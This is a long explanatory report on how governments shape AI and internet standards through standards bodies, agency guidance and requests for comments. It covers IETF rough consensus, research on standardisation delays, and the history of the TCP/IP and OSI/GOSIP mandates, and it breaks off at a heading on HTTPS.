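# What governments can do for AI safety through standards bodies and requests for comments

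## What are standards and requests for comments, and where does government come in?

A technical standard is a written set of rules for building, testing or managing something, which a group agrees on so that people don't have to work out the rules each time. Standards set the size of shipping containers and the format of email messages, for example, and most are voluntary. Governments still influence them by funding research, sending experts to standards committees, buying products that comply and sometimes writing a standard into law. International work on standards for artificial intelligence began in 2017, before most countries had an AI strategy, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023).

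Standards are attractive for AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because they make vague demands specific. Almost everyone can agree that a developer should test a model properly before release, because agreeing commits them to so little. A standard would have to spell out which tests to run, under what conditions, and what the developer must record afterwards.

### What counts as a standard

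The usual definition of a standard comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Under that definition, which Lane (2026) reproduces in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a standard is a document that is based on consensus, is approved by a recognised body, and gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, with the aim of achieving the best possible order in some field. Circular A-119, which contains the US government's rules on standards and was revised by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in 2016, defines consensus as general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity, after objections have had a fair hearing (OMB, 2020, archived copy).

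Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, quoted in a handbook by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2022), compliance with a standard is voluntary, while compliance with a "technical regulation" is mandatory. The same text can be either, depending on whether a legislature or regulator has adopted it. In everyday usage, people call binding rules standards too. The US "standard" for children's car seats, an example from the Ada Lovelace Institute, is binding federal law. It runs to more than 18,000 words and is detailed enough to specify the temperature for washing the test dummies' clothes (71 to 82 °C).

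Agency guidance is another category. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which does measurement research and has no power to regulate, publishes a great deal of advice on AI, most prominently its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. Like a standard, the framework is voluntary, but NIST wrote it under its own authority and no standards body approved it. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a slide deck from March 2026, makes the same distinction between the agency's guidelines and standards.

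Guidance can still come to carry legal weight. When NIST released a draft on cybersecurity for organisations that use AI, a law firm's note, Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, predicted that regulators and people suing companies might treat the draft as a benchmark of reasonable care. The prediction is plausible, but it is a law firm's view rather than a court's finding.

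A de facto standard is a specification that becomes the norm because many people use it, without any formal approval. Blu-ray and HD DVD competed for the market in high-definition discs until Blu-ray won, and governments had little reason to care which one did. Some of the protocols that connect AI agents (systems that plan and take actions with little human direction) to other software have developed the same way, outside the formal standards bodies.

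### What standards are for

Standards do several quite different jobs, and an argument about "AI standards" often goes wrong because the two sides have different jobs in mind.

Interoperability standards let separately built systems work together. ISO and IEC are drafting one, ISO/IEC 25870, that sets out a common data format for reporting AI incidents. Without a common format, two databases of AI incidents may be impossible to merge.

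Measurement standards specify how to measure something, so that results from different laboratories can be compared. ISO/IEC 4213, for example, covers performance metrics for systems that classify items or make recommendations. Such a standard does not necessarily set a minimum acceptable score.

Product safety standards set requirements for the thing being sold. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing such standards for "high-risk" AI systems under the EU's AI Act. Once the EU has formally cited a finished standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to have met the requirements the standard covers.

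Management standards apply mainly to the organisation rather than its products. *AI governance and standards* (2025), published by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents businesses, calls ISO/IEC 42001 the cornerstone of the international AI standards. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to show that it can evaluate and reduce risks, keeps good records on its data and communicates clearly with customers. An independent auditor can verify all of this. But the auditor checks the company's procedures, and a company with excellent procedures can still release a model that behaves badly.

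OMB also divides standards of all these types into performance standards, which state the required result and leave the method open, and prescriptive standards, which specify materials, design or procedure. US agencies are supposed to prefer performance standards where feasible. That is harder to do for AI than for a car seat, because someone must first know how to measure the result.

Showing that a product or organisation meets a standard is called conformity assessment. OMB's definition includes sampling and testing, inspection, certification, audits of management systems, the supplier's own declaration, and accreditation, which means checking the organisations that carry out assessments. A buyer should therefore ask what supports a claim that a product "conforms", because it may be months of laboratory work or a signature from the firm that made it.

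### Who writes them

The formal international standards bodies have, in effect, countries as members. ISO and IEC each admit one national organisation per country, such as ANSI for the United States or the British Standards Institution for the United Kingdom, and many of these organisations are private. A joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, does most of their AI work. National bodies vote on its drafts, and the ISO/IEC (1994) rules for the joint information technology committee required approval from at least 75% of those voting for publication. CEN and CENELEC work in a similar way at European level. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has governments themselves as members.

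Open standards bodies let individuals take part directly, and they publish their drafts and results for free. The main example is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet. It makes decisions by "rough consensus", which means participants have considered and answered every objection, even if some of them still disagree.

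Companies form consortia to work on a shared commercial problem. For example, members of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) write a specification for attaching a record of origin to images and other media. A consortium can move fast because it chooses its members, but critics usually object to that selectivity. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, fits none of these descriptions but also writes AI standards. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute found that the IEEE was moving faster than ISO and IEC on some topics.

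The choice of standards body affects who can influence the standard. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that formal bodies charge membership fees, usually keep current drafts from the public and sell the finished text, sometimes for hundreds of pounds. The people with the expertise and time to take part tend to work for industry. To count as a "voluntary consensus standards body", OMB requires a body to have open procedures, a balance of interests with no single interest dominating, due process, an appeals process and consensus. Documents from bodies that don't meet these criteria can still be technically excellent, but they don't get the preference that US policy gives to consensus standards.

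### Two meanings of "request for comments"

The phrase "request for comments" has two easily confused meanings. The IETF publishes its standards in a numbered series called Requests for Comments, or RFCs. The name dates from the internet's early days, when researchers circulated notes and wanted replies. Today, people comment on drafts before publication, and a published RFC is final. Anyone who wants to change it has to write a new one. The series also includes informational and experimental documents, which are not standards.

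A government request for comments is a public notice in which an agency asks for views. If the agency has questions but no draft yet, the notice is a request for information. US agencies sometimes shorten "request for comments" to RFC too, but from here on, RFC means only a document in the internet series.

NIST has issued both kinds of request on AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reported that in January 2026 NIST's AI testing centre, which had no draft to share, asked developers, deployers and security researchers how they protect AI agents against hijacking and other attacks, and gave them 60 days to answer. In November, NIST (2026) published a complete draft on the terminology of attacks on AI systems, took comments until 18 December, and said it intended the terms to feed into other standards. Later that month, NIST's *Towards Best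 Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February on a draft about "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI.

The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence", but it doesn't refer to a new technology. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with this phrase and keep the old legal definition, according to *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, a Space.com article on how NASA is carrying out the order. NIST's testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* gives its current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

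The two processes also differ in who decides. In the IETF, the group must answer an objection before it can claim rough consensus. An agency collects comments and then makes the decision itself. Formal standards bodies also take comments. According to the International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, the trade agreement requires these bodies to give interested parties in other member countries 60 days to comment before they adopt a standard.

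### Seven things a government can do

A government that wants a standard to exist, or to matter, has roughly seven roles open to it.

1. Paying for research and measurement. In July 2026 NIST announced an AI Technology Evaluation that supplies its own data for grading models in selected areas, as Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported.
2. Convening. NIST runs an AI consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations.
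3. Taking part as one voice among many. NIST supplies an editor for the draft incident-reporting format in SC 42.
4. Writing drafts or whole standards. NIST is preparing "zero drafts" on the testing and documentation of AI, which it means to hand to standards bodies as starting points; the car seat rules are a whole standard of the government's own.
5. Buying by a standard. A public purchaser can require suppliers to meet ISO/IEC 42001.
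6. Referring to it in law. The US workplace safety regulator cites ANSI standards in its rules.
7. Checking compliance. An agency can test a product itself or accept the certificate of a private auditor.

A government's activity in one of these roles doesn't show that it is getting results. In May 2026, more than two years after the NIST AI consortium was set up, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had shared no public record of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

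US policy favors some of these roles over others. A 1995 statute requires agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in buying and regulating instead of "government-unique" ones, unless that would break the law or be impractical, and an agency that uses its own standard must report its reasons. OMB counts a standard as impractical if it would be less useful than another, which gives an agency with a good argument plenty of room to depart from the rule. OMB tells officials to take part in standards bodies on an equal footing with other members. They may vote and chair committees, but should avoid even the appearance of undue influence. If a suitable standard is likely to be ready in time, the agency should help develop it instead of writing a competing one.

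Relying on outside bodies gives governments access to knowledge they lack. A regulator that cites an industry standard can govern a complicated technology without having all the expertise in-house. The ICC favours this approach partly because separate national requirements raise its members' costs, but it accepts that standards are no substitute for government. The weakness is that whoever writes a standard's details also makes the choices hidden in them, though this hardly matters for disc formats.

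### Why AI is awkward to standardise

NIST's slides list several ways AI standards differ from many others. Two of these make the work harder: the standards lag behind the technology, and they are "sociotechnical", meaning they mix social questions with engineering ones.

The delay comes partly from the time it takes to gather contributions from many parties and work towards consensus. Lane expects that AI standards will often arrive after the technology is on the market, especially for generative AI, which produces text and images. Upkeep is also slow. OMB asks agencies to review the standards cited in their regulations every three to five years, or sooner for urgent reasons, while AI companies release new models several times a year.

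Rushing standards is also a problem, because Guide 2 says they should rest on consolidated results of science, technology and experience, and much of that is still missing for AI. *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (Smith, 2026) describes a NIST draft on automated benchmarks, the sets of test questions developers use to compare models. These benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well when tasks are subjective, change over time or involve a person. Many safety questions seem to be of the second kind. This holds back standards for some safety practices much more than for others.

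Even ordinary technical words in standards can raise social questions. The EU has asked for standards on whether a dataset is "representative", and the Ada Lovelace Institute asks whether that is a mathematical property, a legal issue or a moral question. Similarly, a standard for "robustness" requires someone to decide how much testing is enough and which situations to test first. It is not obvious that committees of industry engineers have the standing to answer such questions for everyone else.

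Standards can still include value judgements. US employment practice has long used a "four-fifths rule", which counts a group's selection rate as a warning sign of discrimination if it is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. That threshold is a value judgement, and people manage to work with it. Many medical standards also include value judgements. The Ada Lovelace Institute says they work in medicine because there are other safeguards, since regulators assess new drugs before patients get them and a doctor who followed the standard can still have to answer to a court.

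## How does the IETF make a standard, and what part do governments play?

The internet's standards came out of a government project, but government officials didn't write them. In 1969 the US Department of Defense began operating ARPANET, a network that let researchers in different places share computers. The department's research agency paid for it and contractors built the hardware. An informal group of graduate students developed the rules for exchanging data between the connected computers, as Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond recount in *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026). The group deliberately named its numbered notes Requests for Comments to signal informality, and its ground rules were that "anyone could say anything and that nothing was official".

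The Defense Department continued to fund most of the early work, including TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that still carries internet traffic. The IETF grew out of the same research community in January 1986, and within two years it was open to anyone interested. The government's presence then declined as companies joined. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) cites a report that the IETF's 1990 meetings drew about 100 people each, roughly a third of them from military and civilian agencies. The last restrictions on commercial traffic ended in 1995. By 2001 more than 80% of participants had private-sector email addresses, up from about half in 1993.

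### How a proposal becomes a standard

The IETF follows the basic procedure that Bradner (1996) set out in *The Internet Standards Process*, also known as RFC 2026. IETF participants are rewriting that document, and the rewrite has to go through the same procedure, so it makes a convenient example.

Anyone can start by posting an Internet-Draft, a working text in a public repository. A draft has no official standing and expires after six months unless someone revises it. Suppliers must not claim that their products comply with it. The rewrite of RFC 2026 first appeared as an Internet-Draft. The October 2024 version in the IETF (2024) archive merges RFC 2026 with several later amendments, and it had gone to an existing group, GENDISPATCH, for advice on the next step.

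A draft can go forward without a working group, but most that succeed have one. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up of about twenty mostly long-standing participants, manages the standards process and decides whether to create a group. It publicly announced the proposal for one group, procon, before deciding whether to create it, when the group still had no chair. Each group has a charter that fixes what it may work on. Procon's charter, on the IETF's page *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*, allows only "narrow updates" to the IETF's governance documents.

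That limit turned out to matter. In June 2026 the editors removed some passages that clarified the rules but didn't come from any of the documents they were merging. Dan Bernstein, a participant, had spotted them, and the IESG member responsible for the group had agreed with him, according to slides by Salz and Bradner (2026), *2026bis update*. (This is the same Bradner who wrote the 1996 version.)

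When a working group's chair thinks a text is nearly finished, the group holds a last call for comments. The IETF listed version 11 of the rewrite at this stage in July 2026. The IESG then reviews the text and issues its own last call to the whole IETF. That call must last at least two weeks, or four if no working group sponsored the draft, and anyone may comment. The IESG can commission an independent technical review, and it doesn't have to accept the working group's recommendation. If it approves the text, the RFC Editor publishes it as an RFC.

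A document about procedure stops there, but a technical protocol can advance to another level. It starts as a Proposed Standard, which means the design is stable and well reviewed. Bradner advises people to treat Proposed Standards as immature and not to use them in systems where disruption would be serious. An idea that is too new or controversial for this level can be published as an Experimental RFC instead. One change to how TCP handles congestion was published this way, and its supporters later resubmitted the ideas as a standard.

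The second level is Internet Standard. Housley, Crocker and Burger (2011), in *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels*, also known as RFC 6410, set four conditions for it:

- At least two independent implementations work together, and people use them widely and successfully.
- The text has no known errors that would stop a new implementation from working with existing ones.
- It has no unused features that make it much harder to implement.
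- If the technology needs a patent licence, at least two implementers have separately obtained and used one.

The IESG then holds another last call, of at least four weeks.

Housley and colleagues acknowledged that the vast majority of protocols stay at the first level for good, which is why they cut the number of levels from three to two. A government that accepted only full Internet Standards in its purchasing would therefore exclude most of what the IETF produces. Housley and colleagues also dropped a required annual review that nobody had been carrying out, since skipping it had apparently done no harm.

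Under RFC 2026, a Proposed Standard usually doesn't need an implementation, though having one counts strongly in a draft's favour and the IESG may require one for core protocols. This is less strict than the IETF's reputation for insisting on "running code", meaning software that already works. Bucknall and colleagues, however, write that IETF proposals had to come with working implementations, and they see this as one reason TCP/IP beat OSI, a rival that formal standards bodies designed largely on paper.

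### What rough consensus requires

The chair of each IETF working group decides when the group has reached rough consensus. The IETF doesn't take votes, partly because it has no members and nobody could say who was entitled to vote.

*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014, RFC 7282) advises chairs to look for unanswered objections instead of counting supporters. It suggests asking "Can anyone not live with choice A?", because asking whether everyone is happy with choice A will always produce complaints. The group then has to deal with each objection on its technical merits. It may change the design, or it may decide that the problem is real but not worth fixing, in which case the consensus is only "rough".

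Resnick gives two examples. In the first, 100 people support a protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus, despite the 100 supporters. In the second, about half a dozen experts settle on a design, but one who lost the argument gets 100 colleagues to email the group in support of the alternative. The chair asks each colleague for new information, and none replies. The chair can then declare rough consensus for the design despite the 100 emails.

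Some apparent agreements don't count as consensus either. If people drop an objection because they are exhausted, or in exchange for someone dropping an objection to their own proposal, the technical problems remain. Chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against an option, which gives them a rough sense of opinion without suggesting that they are counting votes. Resnick thinks chairs should use a hum to start a discussion, never to settle it.

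The IETF may not always work like this in practice. Under RFC 2418, the older rules for working groups from 1998, rough consensus is the group's "dominant view", and 51% is too little while 99% is more than enough. Resnick denies that percentages can decide the matter. One reader complained, in *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013), that his draft made fundamental changes to existing practice while claiming to clarify it. Resnick himself says that many IETF decisions have become indistinguishable from votes. His account is best read as describing how rough consensus ought to work, and some chairs follow it better than others. Anyone who thinks a chair has got it wrong can appeal, and a technical error is always a valid ground.

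### Who picks the leaders

The IESG has a lot of discretion, so it matters who sits on it. A nominating committee chooses its members, along with those of the Internet Architecture Board, which sets long-term technical direction. The committee's ten voting members serve for a year, and the IETF draws them at random from eligible volunteers. One way to qualify is to have attended three of the last five IETF meetings. The committee nominates one candidate for each open post, and another body must confirm the choice.

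Random selection makes it hard to campaign for a post, because nobody knows in advance who will be choosing. A large employer could still try to flood the pool with volunteers, a risk the IETF discusses under the heading "NomCom Capture". The main defence is a limit of two committee members from any one organisation.

*IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process*, edited by Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, also allows participants to remove a leader mid-term. According to Bucknall and colleagues, twenty people who would qualify for the nominating committee sign a petition, the IETF forms a recall committee in the same random way, and three-quarters of that committee must vote for removal.

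### What officials can do there

Governments have no formal role in the IETF's process. There are no national delegations or seats reserved for governments, so an official takes part as an individual, with the same standing as a student or an engineer from Google. A government can still pay for research that ends up in a draft, as the Defense Department did, and employ people who know enough to be useful in a working group.

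If chairs follow Resnick's principles, a government gains nothing by sending many officials, but one official who finds a real flaw can hold up a draft until the group deals with it. That official has to be there when the group discusses the flaw, and participation takes time. The rewrite of RFC 2026, which mostly merges existing texts, was still in working-group last call 21 months after the October 2024 draft. An agency that wants to influence a new protocol should probably expect to pay someone to participate for several years. In Simcoe's data, only about 5% of drafts from 1993 to 2003 had an author with a US government email address.

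### Why decisions slowed down

The IETF took longer and longer to finish standards during the 1990s. Simcoe wanted to know whether this was because companies had more money at stake and fought harder over the details. For instance, Microsoft and AOL both submitted proposals to the working group on instant messaging while competing for that market.

He collected 3,521 drafts that working groups considered between 1993 and 2003 and analysed the 2,601 that their authors revised at least once. He measured commercial interest by what he called the "suit-to-beard ratio", the share of company addresses on each working group's mailing list over the year before a draft appeared.

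A simple comparison would be misleading, because groups with more companies in them might also have harder technical problems. Simcoe's solution was to use the IETF's other publications as a control group. Informational and Experimental RFCs go through the same process, often in the same working groups, but they carry no endorsement, so companies have much less reason to fight over them. His model was:

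$$T = \alpha I + \beta D + \tau (D \times I) + \theta X + \varepsilon$$

Here *T* is the number of days from the first draft to the last, *I* is 1 for a standard and 0 for other RFCs, *D* is the company share in percentage points, *X* stands for other characteristics of the draft and the group, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient of interest is *τ*, the extra delay that each additional point of company share adds for standards, beyond its effect on other RFCs.

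Simcoe's main estimate of *τ* was 7.8 extra days for each percentage point of company share. That share rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies about eight extra months for a typical standard. This is a large effect, since the average Proposed Standard took 774 days. The delays were longest for protocols close to the applications people use, where companies were inventing new products, and shorter for the lower layers, which engineers had mostly settled before the companies arrived.

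The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Estimates from the main models range from 4.2 days per point, for standards on their own, to 12.3 days, or from about four months to a year in total. Part of the 7.8 days comes from the control group, because Informational and Experimental RFCs came out about three days sooner for each extra point of company share. Simcoe also measured commercial conflict using patents held by the authors' employers, and found no clear effect in the main comparison. Authors can move a controversial draft from one track to the other, which blurs the comparison, but his checks for this didn't weaken the result.

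The extra time was not necessarily wasted. In Simcoe's theoretical model, some delay is worthwhile because the technology improves while people argue, and he did not measure how much the delays harmed users.

Drafts by academic and non-profit authors were delayed about five additional months on the standards track, possibly because these authors had less to offer companies in a compromise. Simcoe found no evidence of a similar delay for US government authors, but they wrote so few drafts that he could have missed one.

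### Who writes the drafts, and the charge of capture

The IETF is open to everyone, but a fairly small group does much of the writing. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis in which the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of RFC drafts from 2010 to 2019. Some concentration is normal in a volunteer organisation, and we can't tell from this figure who employed these people. Still, contributors from a handful of companies proposed many of the key protocols.

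Critics say corporations have captured the IETF. Companies can pay engineers to work on standards full time, and the IETF treats those engineers as individuals. Charities and consumer groups can rarely afford to pay people to do this work, and some critics add that the IETF's confrontational style drives their representatives away.

A company can't buy a decision directly. It can't outvote anyone or choose who sits on the nominating committee, and its engineers have to answer objections like everyone else. Simcoe's results offer some support for this. If one company had taken control, we would expect decisions to get faster, but they slowed down, which looks more like rival companies blocking each other.

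The IETF's rules about objections are a good answer to the claim that a single company runs it, but a weaker answer to the claim that industry as a whole does. The rules only help people who take part and understand the draft, and they don't help anyone write an alternative. If every company in a working group would prefer to ignore some harm to the public, there may be nobody there to object. A government official with technical training could raise the objection without any special powers.

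### Should a law ask for a standard that doesn't exist yet?

In *Bridging the Gap Between Standards and Policy* (2025), Mark Nottingham, a veteran of web standards work, argues that legislators often misuse bodies like the IETF. Only policymakers have a mandate to make policy, but they lack the engineers' knowledge of how the technology works. Nottingham gives four reasons why it tends to fail when a legislature announces a goal, requires compliance with some future standard and leaves the engineers to write it.

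First, internet standards are normally voluntary, so a bad one fails when nobody uses it. A legal requirement removes that test. It also makes a collaborative group competitive, because companies that the law will bind fight over their own obligations. Second, consensus works when people broadly want the same thing, and engineers have no special skill at settling conflicts between social values. Third, countries want different things, while the IETF wants one internet that works everywhere. Fourth, an unelected technical group has no legitimate authority to make a contested political decision.

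He advises policymakers to wait until a standard exists and has had some success in the market before referring to it in law. Until then, they can hint that one would be welcome. He admits that this approach depends on someone wanting to write the standard, and that it will be slow.

Simcoe's study makes the first reason more believable. It found that groups took longer to agree when the commercial stakes were higher, and a coming law raises those stakes, though the study didn't examine legal mandates. The figures on authorship are relevant to the fourth reason, since the body is a poor substitute for a parliament if a tenth of its contributors write a third or more of the drafts.

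The history of web encryption fits the advice to wait less well. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the IETF published the standard for HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, in 2000, but half of the most popular websites still didn't use it by default in 2017. The technology worked, and online payments had relied on it for years because the card industry required it. But HTTPS was expensive and difficult to set up, and websites without it suffered little direct harm, even though their visitors were exposed to eavesdropping. Widespread use came only after a project called Let's Encrypt made certificates cheaper and easier to get, browsers started warning users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required HTTPS on all federal websites by the end of 2016.

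Low uptake therefore doesn't always mean that a standard is bad. When the burden of adopting a standard falls on one group and the benefits go to another, even a good standard can go largely unadopted for a very long time. Nottingham's rule still holds if "some success" means that a standard has been shown to work in a demanding setting, as HTTPS had been in online payments long before 2016. If it means that most of the market has adopted the standard, the rule would have prevented government help when it was most useful.

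Nottingham also suggests creating a separate body between the engineers and the legislators. It would decide which existing standards, with which settings, meet a goal that a government has already chosen. The European Commission presented a plan for a forum like this on internet security at an IETF meeting in 2025. Nottingham expects that the policymaker may need to keep the power to overrule objections, so such a forum would be less independent than an IETF working group. It could also choose only among options that engineers had already built into the technology, so a government with an unusual requirement would still need someone in the working group years earlier.

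## When have government mandates spread an internet standard, and when have they failed?

Nottingham advises governments to wait until a standard has had some success before they put it into law. Governments haven't always waited, so past cases offer some test of his advice. They have pushed at least five internet standards: TCP/IP, its rival OSI, HTTPS, a privacy signal called Do Not Track, and the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) for making websites usable for disabled people. TCP/IP and HTTPS spread almost everywhere. OSI and Do Not Track failed. Laws in many countries cite WCAG, but most websites still don't meet it.

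### The ARPANET deadline

Until the end of 1982, ARPANET's computers exchanged data using an older set of rules, the Network Control Program (NCP), which assumed a single uniform network. The Defense Department was also building radio and satellite networks, and Bucknall and colleagues explain that NCP couldn't handle their different packet sizes, delays and faults. TCP/IP could join all these networks, but everyone on ARPANET would have to switch to it.

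*NCP/TCP Transition Plan* (Postel, 1981) required each organisation with computers on the network to start installing TCP/IP by 1 January 1982, and the whole network to finish switching by 1 January 1983. Until then, relay machines would pass traffic between computers that had converted and those that hadn't. In March 1982 the US Department of Defense declared TCP/IP its official standard. It planned to turn off NCP, the older protocol, at the deadline, so any computer that hadn't converted would lose access to the network (Internet Society, 2016).

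The mandate was harsh, and it worked. Vint Cerf, who co-designed TCP/IP, later recalled that the network's managers blocked NCP for one day in the middle of 1982 and for two days that autumn, which showed sites that hadn't switched what was coming. Some sites asked for an extension and didn't get one. In *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, Bärwolff (2009) interpreted the progress reports as showing a changeover that ran from early 1982 to the middle of 1983, with the 1 January 1983 deadline partway through. People often call that date a "flag day", though, meaning that everyone switched at the same moment.

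The Defense Department had advantages that most governments lack when they issue a mandate. It owned the network, which connected only a few hundred computers, so it could enforce the rule by turning off the old protocol. It had also paid for much of the software. When Postel wrote the plan, working versions of the Internet Protocol (the "IP" half of TCP/IP) already existed for several kinds of computer. The department then gave contracts to Berkeley, MIT and others to write versions of TCP/IP for popular operating systems, according to ETHW, a wiki on the history of engineering.

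### How governments came to back OSI

Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) began as an attempt to weaken IBM and the state telephone monopolies, which preferred network designs that protected their existing businesses. In *OSI*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the historian Andrew Russell traces it to 1977, when representatives of the British computer industry asked ISO for standards that would let different manufacturers' machines work together. An open standard would give smaller firms a chance to compete.

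IBM and the telephone companies also took part, since ISO's rules let any interested party join. Delegates from ten countries came to the first full meeting in 1978, and one of the Americans later wrote that IBM's representatives played the others "like a violin". The worst technical dispute was over how data should travel. The computer engineers wanted to route each packet separately, as in TCP/IP, while the telephone engineers wanted to set up a connection first, as in a phone call. They settled it by putting both options into the standard, the kind of bargain that Resnick later warned IETF chairs about. The compromise made OSI larger and more complicated, and it became hard to build products that worked with each other.

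By the mid-1980s, however, OSI looked like the winner. The European Economic Community supported it, as did national governments in Europe, North America and Asia, and IBM had invested heavily in it. The Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015) goes further and claims that almost every government actively opposed the internet, which they saw as a non-standard American technology. The Hall of Fame honours the internet's pioneers, so it may be inclined to exaggerate the opposition. Russell gives a more sympathetic explanation: the managers of the internet's subsidised backbone didn't allow commercial traffic until 1992, so a business that wanted to connect different makes of computer had little choice but OSI.

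The US government had paid for the development of TCP/IP, but in 1985 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended that the Defense Department move to a competitor, OSI. The department agreed. Cerf (2022), in *GOSIP & compliance*, a discussion on an internet history mailing list, recalled that the council's experts had found the two sides' transport protocols essentially equivalent and had preferred OSI because it had the support of ISO, a formal standards body.

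### What the US mandate required

OSI contained so many options that two agencies could each buy OSI equipment and still be unable to exchange a file. In September 1986 the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) held the first meeting of a group from 19 federal organisations to choose among the options. The result was a purchasing specification called the Government OSI Profile, or GOSIP. History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action* quotes one of the officials responsible, who was glad that the government only had to refer to other bodies' standards rather than write and maintain its own. Australia, Canada, Japan, Sweden, the United Kingdom and West Germany published similar profiles.

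The Commerce Department issued GOSIP as a federal standard on 24 August 1988. From 15 August 1990, agencies had to specify GOSIP's protocols when they bought network products or services for jobs those protocols covered, such as email and file transfer. NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) added more protocols, including one for using a computer remotely, and required them in purchases begun after 3 October 1992.

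These rules left agencies a lot of freedom. NIST allowed them to buy other protocols, including proprietary ones, alongside GOSIP's "for the indefinite future". The head of an agency could also waive the requirement if complying would harm the work of whoever ran the computer system, or would impose a major cost that savings across the government didn't offset. The agency then had to explain its decision in writing, send a copy to NIST, notify two congressional committees and publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Buying both sets of protocols was probably easier than getting a waiver.

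The military's mandate had the same weakness. The Department of Defense's *Open Systems Interconnection Protocols* (1988), a memo to the armed services, gave OSI equal status with TCP/IP until August 1990, when OSI would become the "sole mandatory interoperable protocol suite". Even then, the services could also buy TCP/IP if they needed it for operations.

Supporters of TCP/IP understood how useful this was. In August 1990, the month the mandate took effect, the internet's leadership published its official view of the policy in an informational RFC, *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990). Cerf said decades later that he and Mills, who worked at NIST, had written it so that people could keep using TCP/IP indefinitely while OSI products matured.

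### Why agencies kept using TCP/IP

OSI products were late. In July 1987 the Defense Department still called the OSI protocols experimental because it had so little experience running them. A month earlier, a trade magazine had reported that the Corporation for Open Systems, a non-profit set up to test OSI products, had chosen TCP/IP for its internal network because its computer supplier, Sun Microsystems, didn't support OSI yet. In April 1991, eight months after the mandate began, NIST could say only that products for its updated list of protocols "are or soon will be available from major vendors". Its rules for testing whether products conformed to GOSIP were still only a proposal.

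The OSI products that did exist could be very expensive. Carpenter (2022), a former network manager at the physics laboratory CERN, recalled in the same mailing-list discussion as Cerf that in about 1983 the licence for a single OSI protocol for a microprocessor started at $50,000. TCP/IP was effectively free with the Unix operating system because of the Defense Department's earlier spending. ISO also charged for paper copies of the OSI standards, while RFCs were free. CERN formally adopted an OSI strategy in 1985 and publicly abandoned it for TCP/IP in 1989.

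Network administrators also noticed that GOSIP covered only what they bought. According to an earlier paper by Russell, quoted on the list, many resisted the policy and kept running TCP/IP, which the mandate did not prohibit. An agency could therefore comply fully with GOSIP without using the OSI software it bought.

Companies responded to the expected demand. An engineer who had worked at Sun recalled, in a mailing-list thread about Russell's article *OSI*, that the company had a large group building OSI software. The engineer said Sun's marketing staff wanted 20 times as many people on OSI as on TCP/IP, because they thought only a few researchers would ever use TCP/IP. Official support for OSI probably helped convince them, so the policy may have led suppliers to build OSI software without greatly increasing its use.

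Much the same happened in Europe. Crocker (2022) managed a team that sold both OSI and TCP/IP software in the late 1980s. He remembered Europe as the centre of support for OSI, but also as a major source of his company's TCP/IP revenue. EUnet, a European network, had to write a plan for its transition to OSI, but Johan Helsingius, whose message Carpenter was answering, said everyone had known nobody would use it. Bucknall and colleagues report that by the early 1990s, many of the ISO committees working on OSI were organising their work by email over TCP/IP.

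### How the mandate ended

Cerf believes he started the process in 1992 when, as president of the Internet Society, he asked NIST for a new panel to compare OSI with TCP/IP. He couldn't find any letters to confirm this and warned that he might be misremembering. NIST did set up a panel, which concluded in May 1994 that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs. The panel recommended that agencies choose protocols on technical and market grounds, as well as on whether they were recognised standards.

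NIST then published a government request for comments on dropping the requirement, open from 14 September to 27 October 1994. Medin (1994), in *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179*, forwarded the notice to fellow engineers and urged them to write in support, because the "special interests" on the other side would certainly write too.

The mandate ended in May 1995, less than five years after it took effect. In *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995), NIST removed the requirement to specify GOSIP and told agencies to use open, voluntary standards such as those of the IETF, the ITU and ISO. NIST later withdrew other federal standards, and explained in its list of *Federal Information Processing Standards Publications* that the government no longer needed to mandate standards that duplicated industry's own.

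A few pieces of OSI survived. According to alvestrand.no, an internet engineer's site, X.400 for email and X.500 for directories were the only protocols that spread significantly because of the government mandates. A related standard, X.509, defines the format of the digital certificates that websites still use to prove their identity when a browser connects over HTTPS.

### HTTPS and the federal websites

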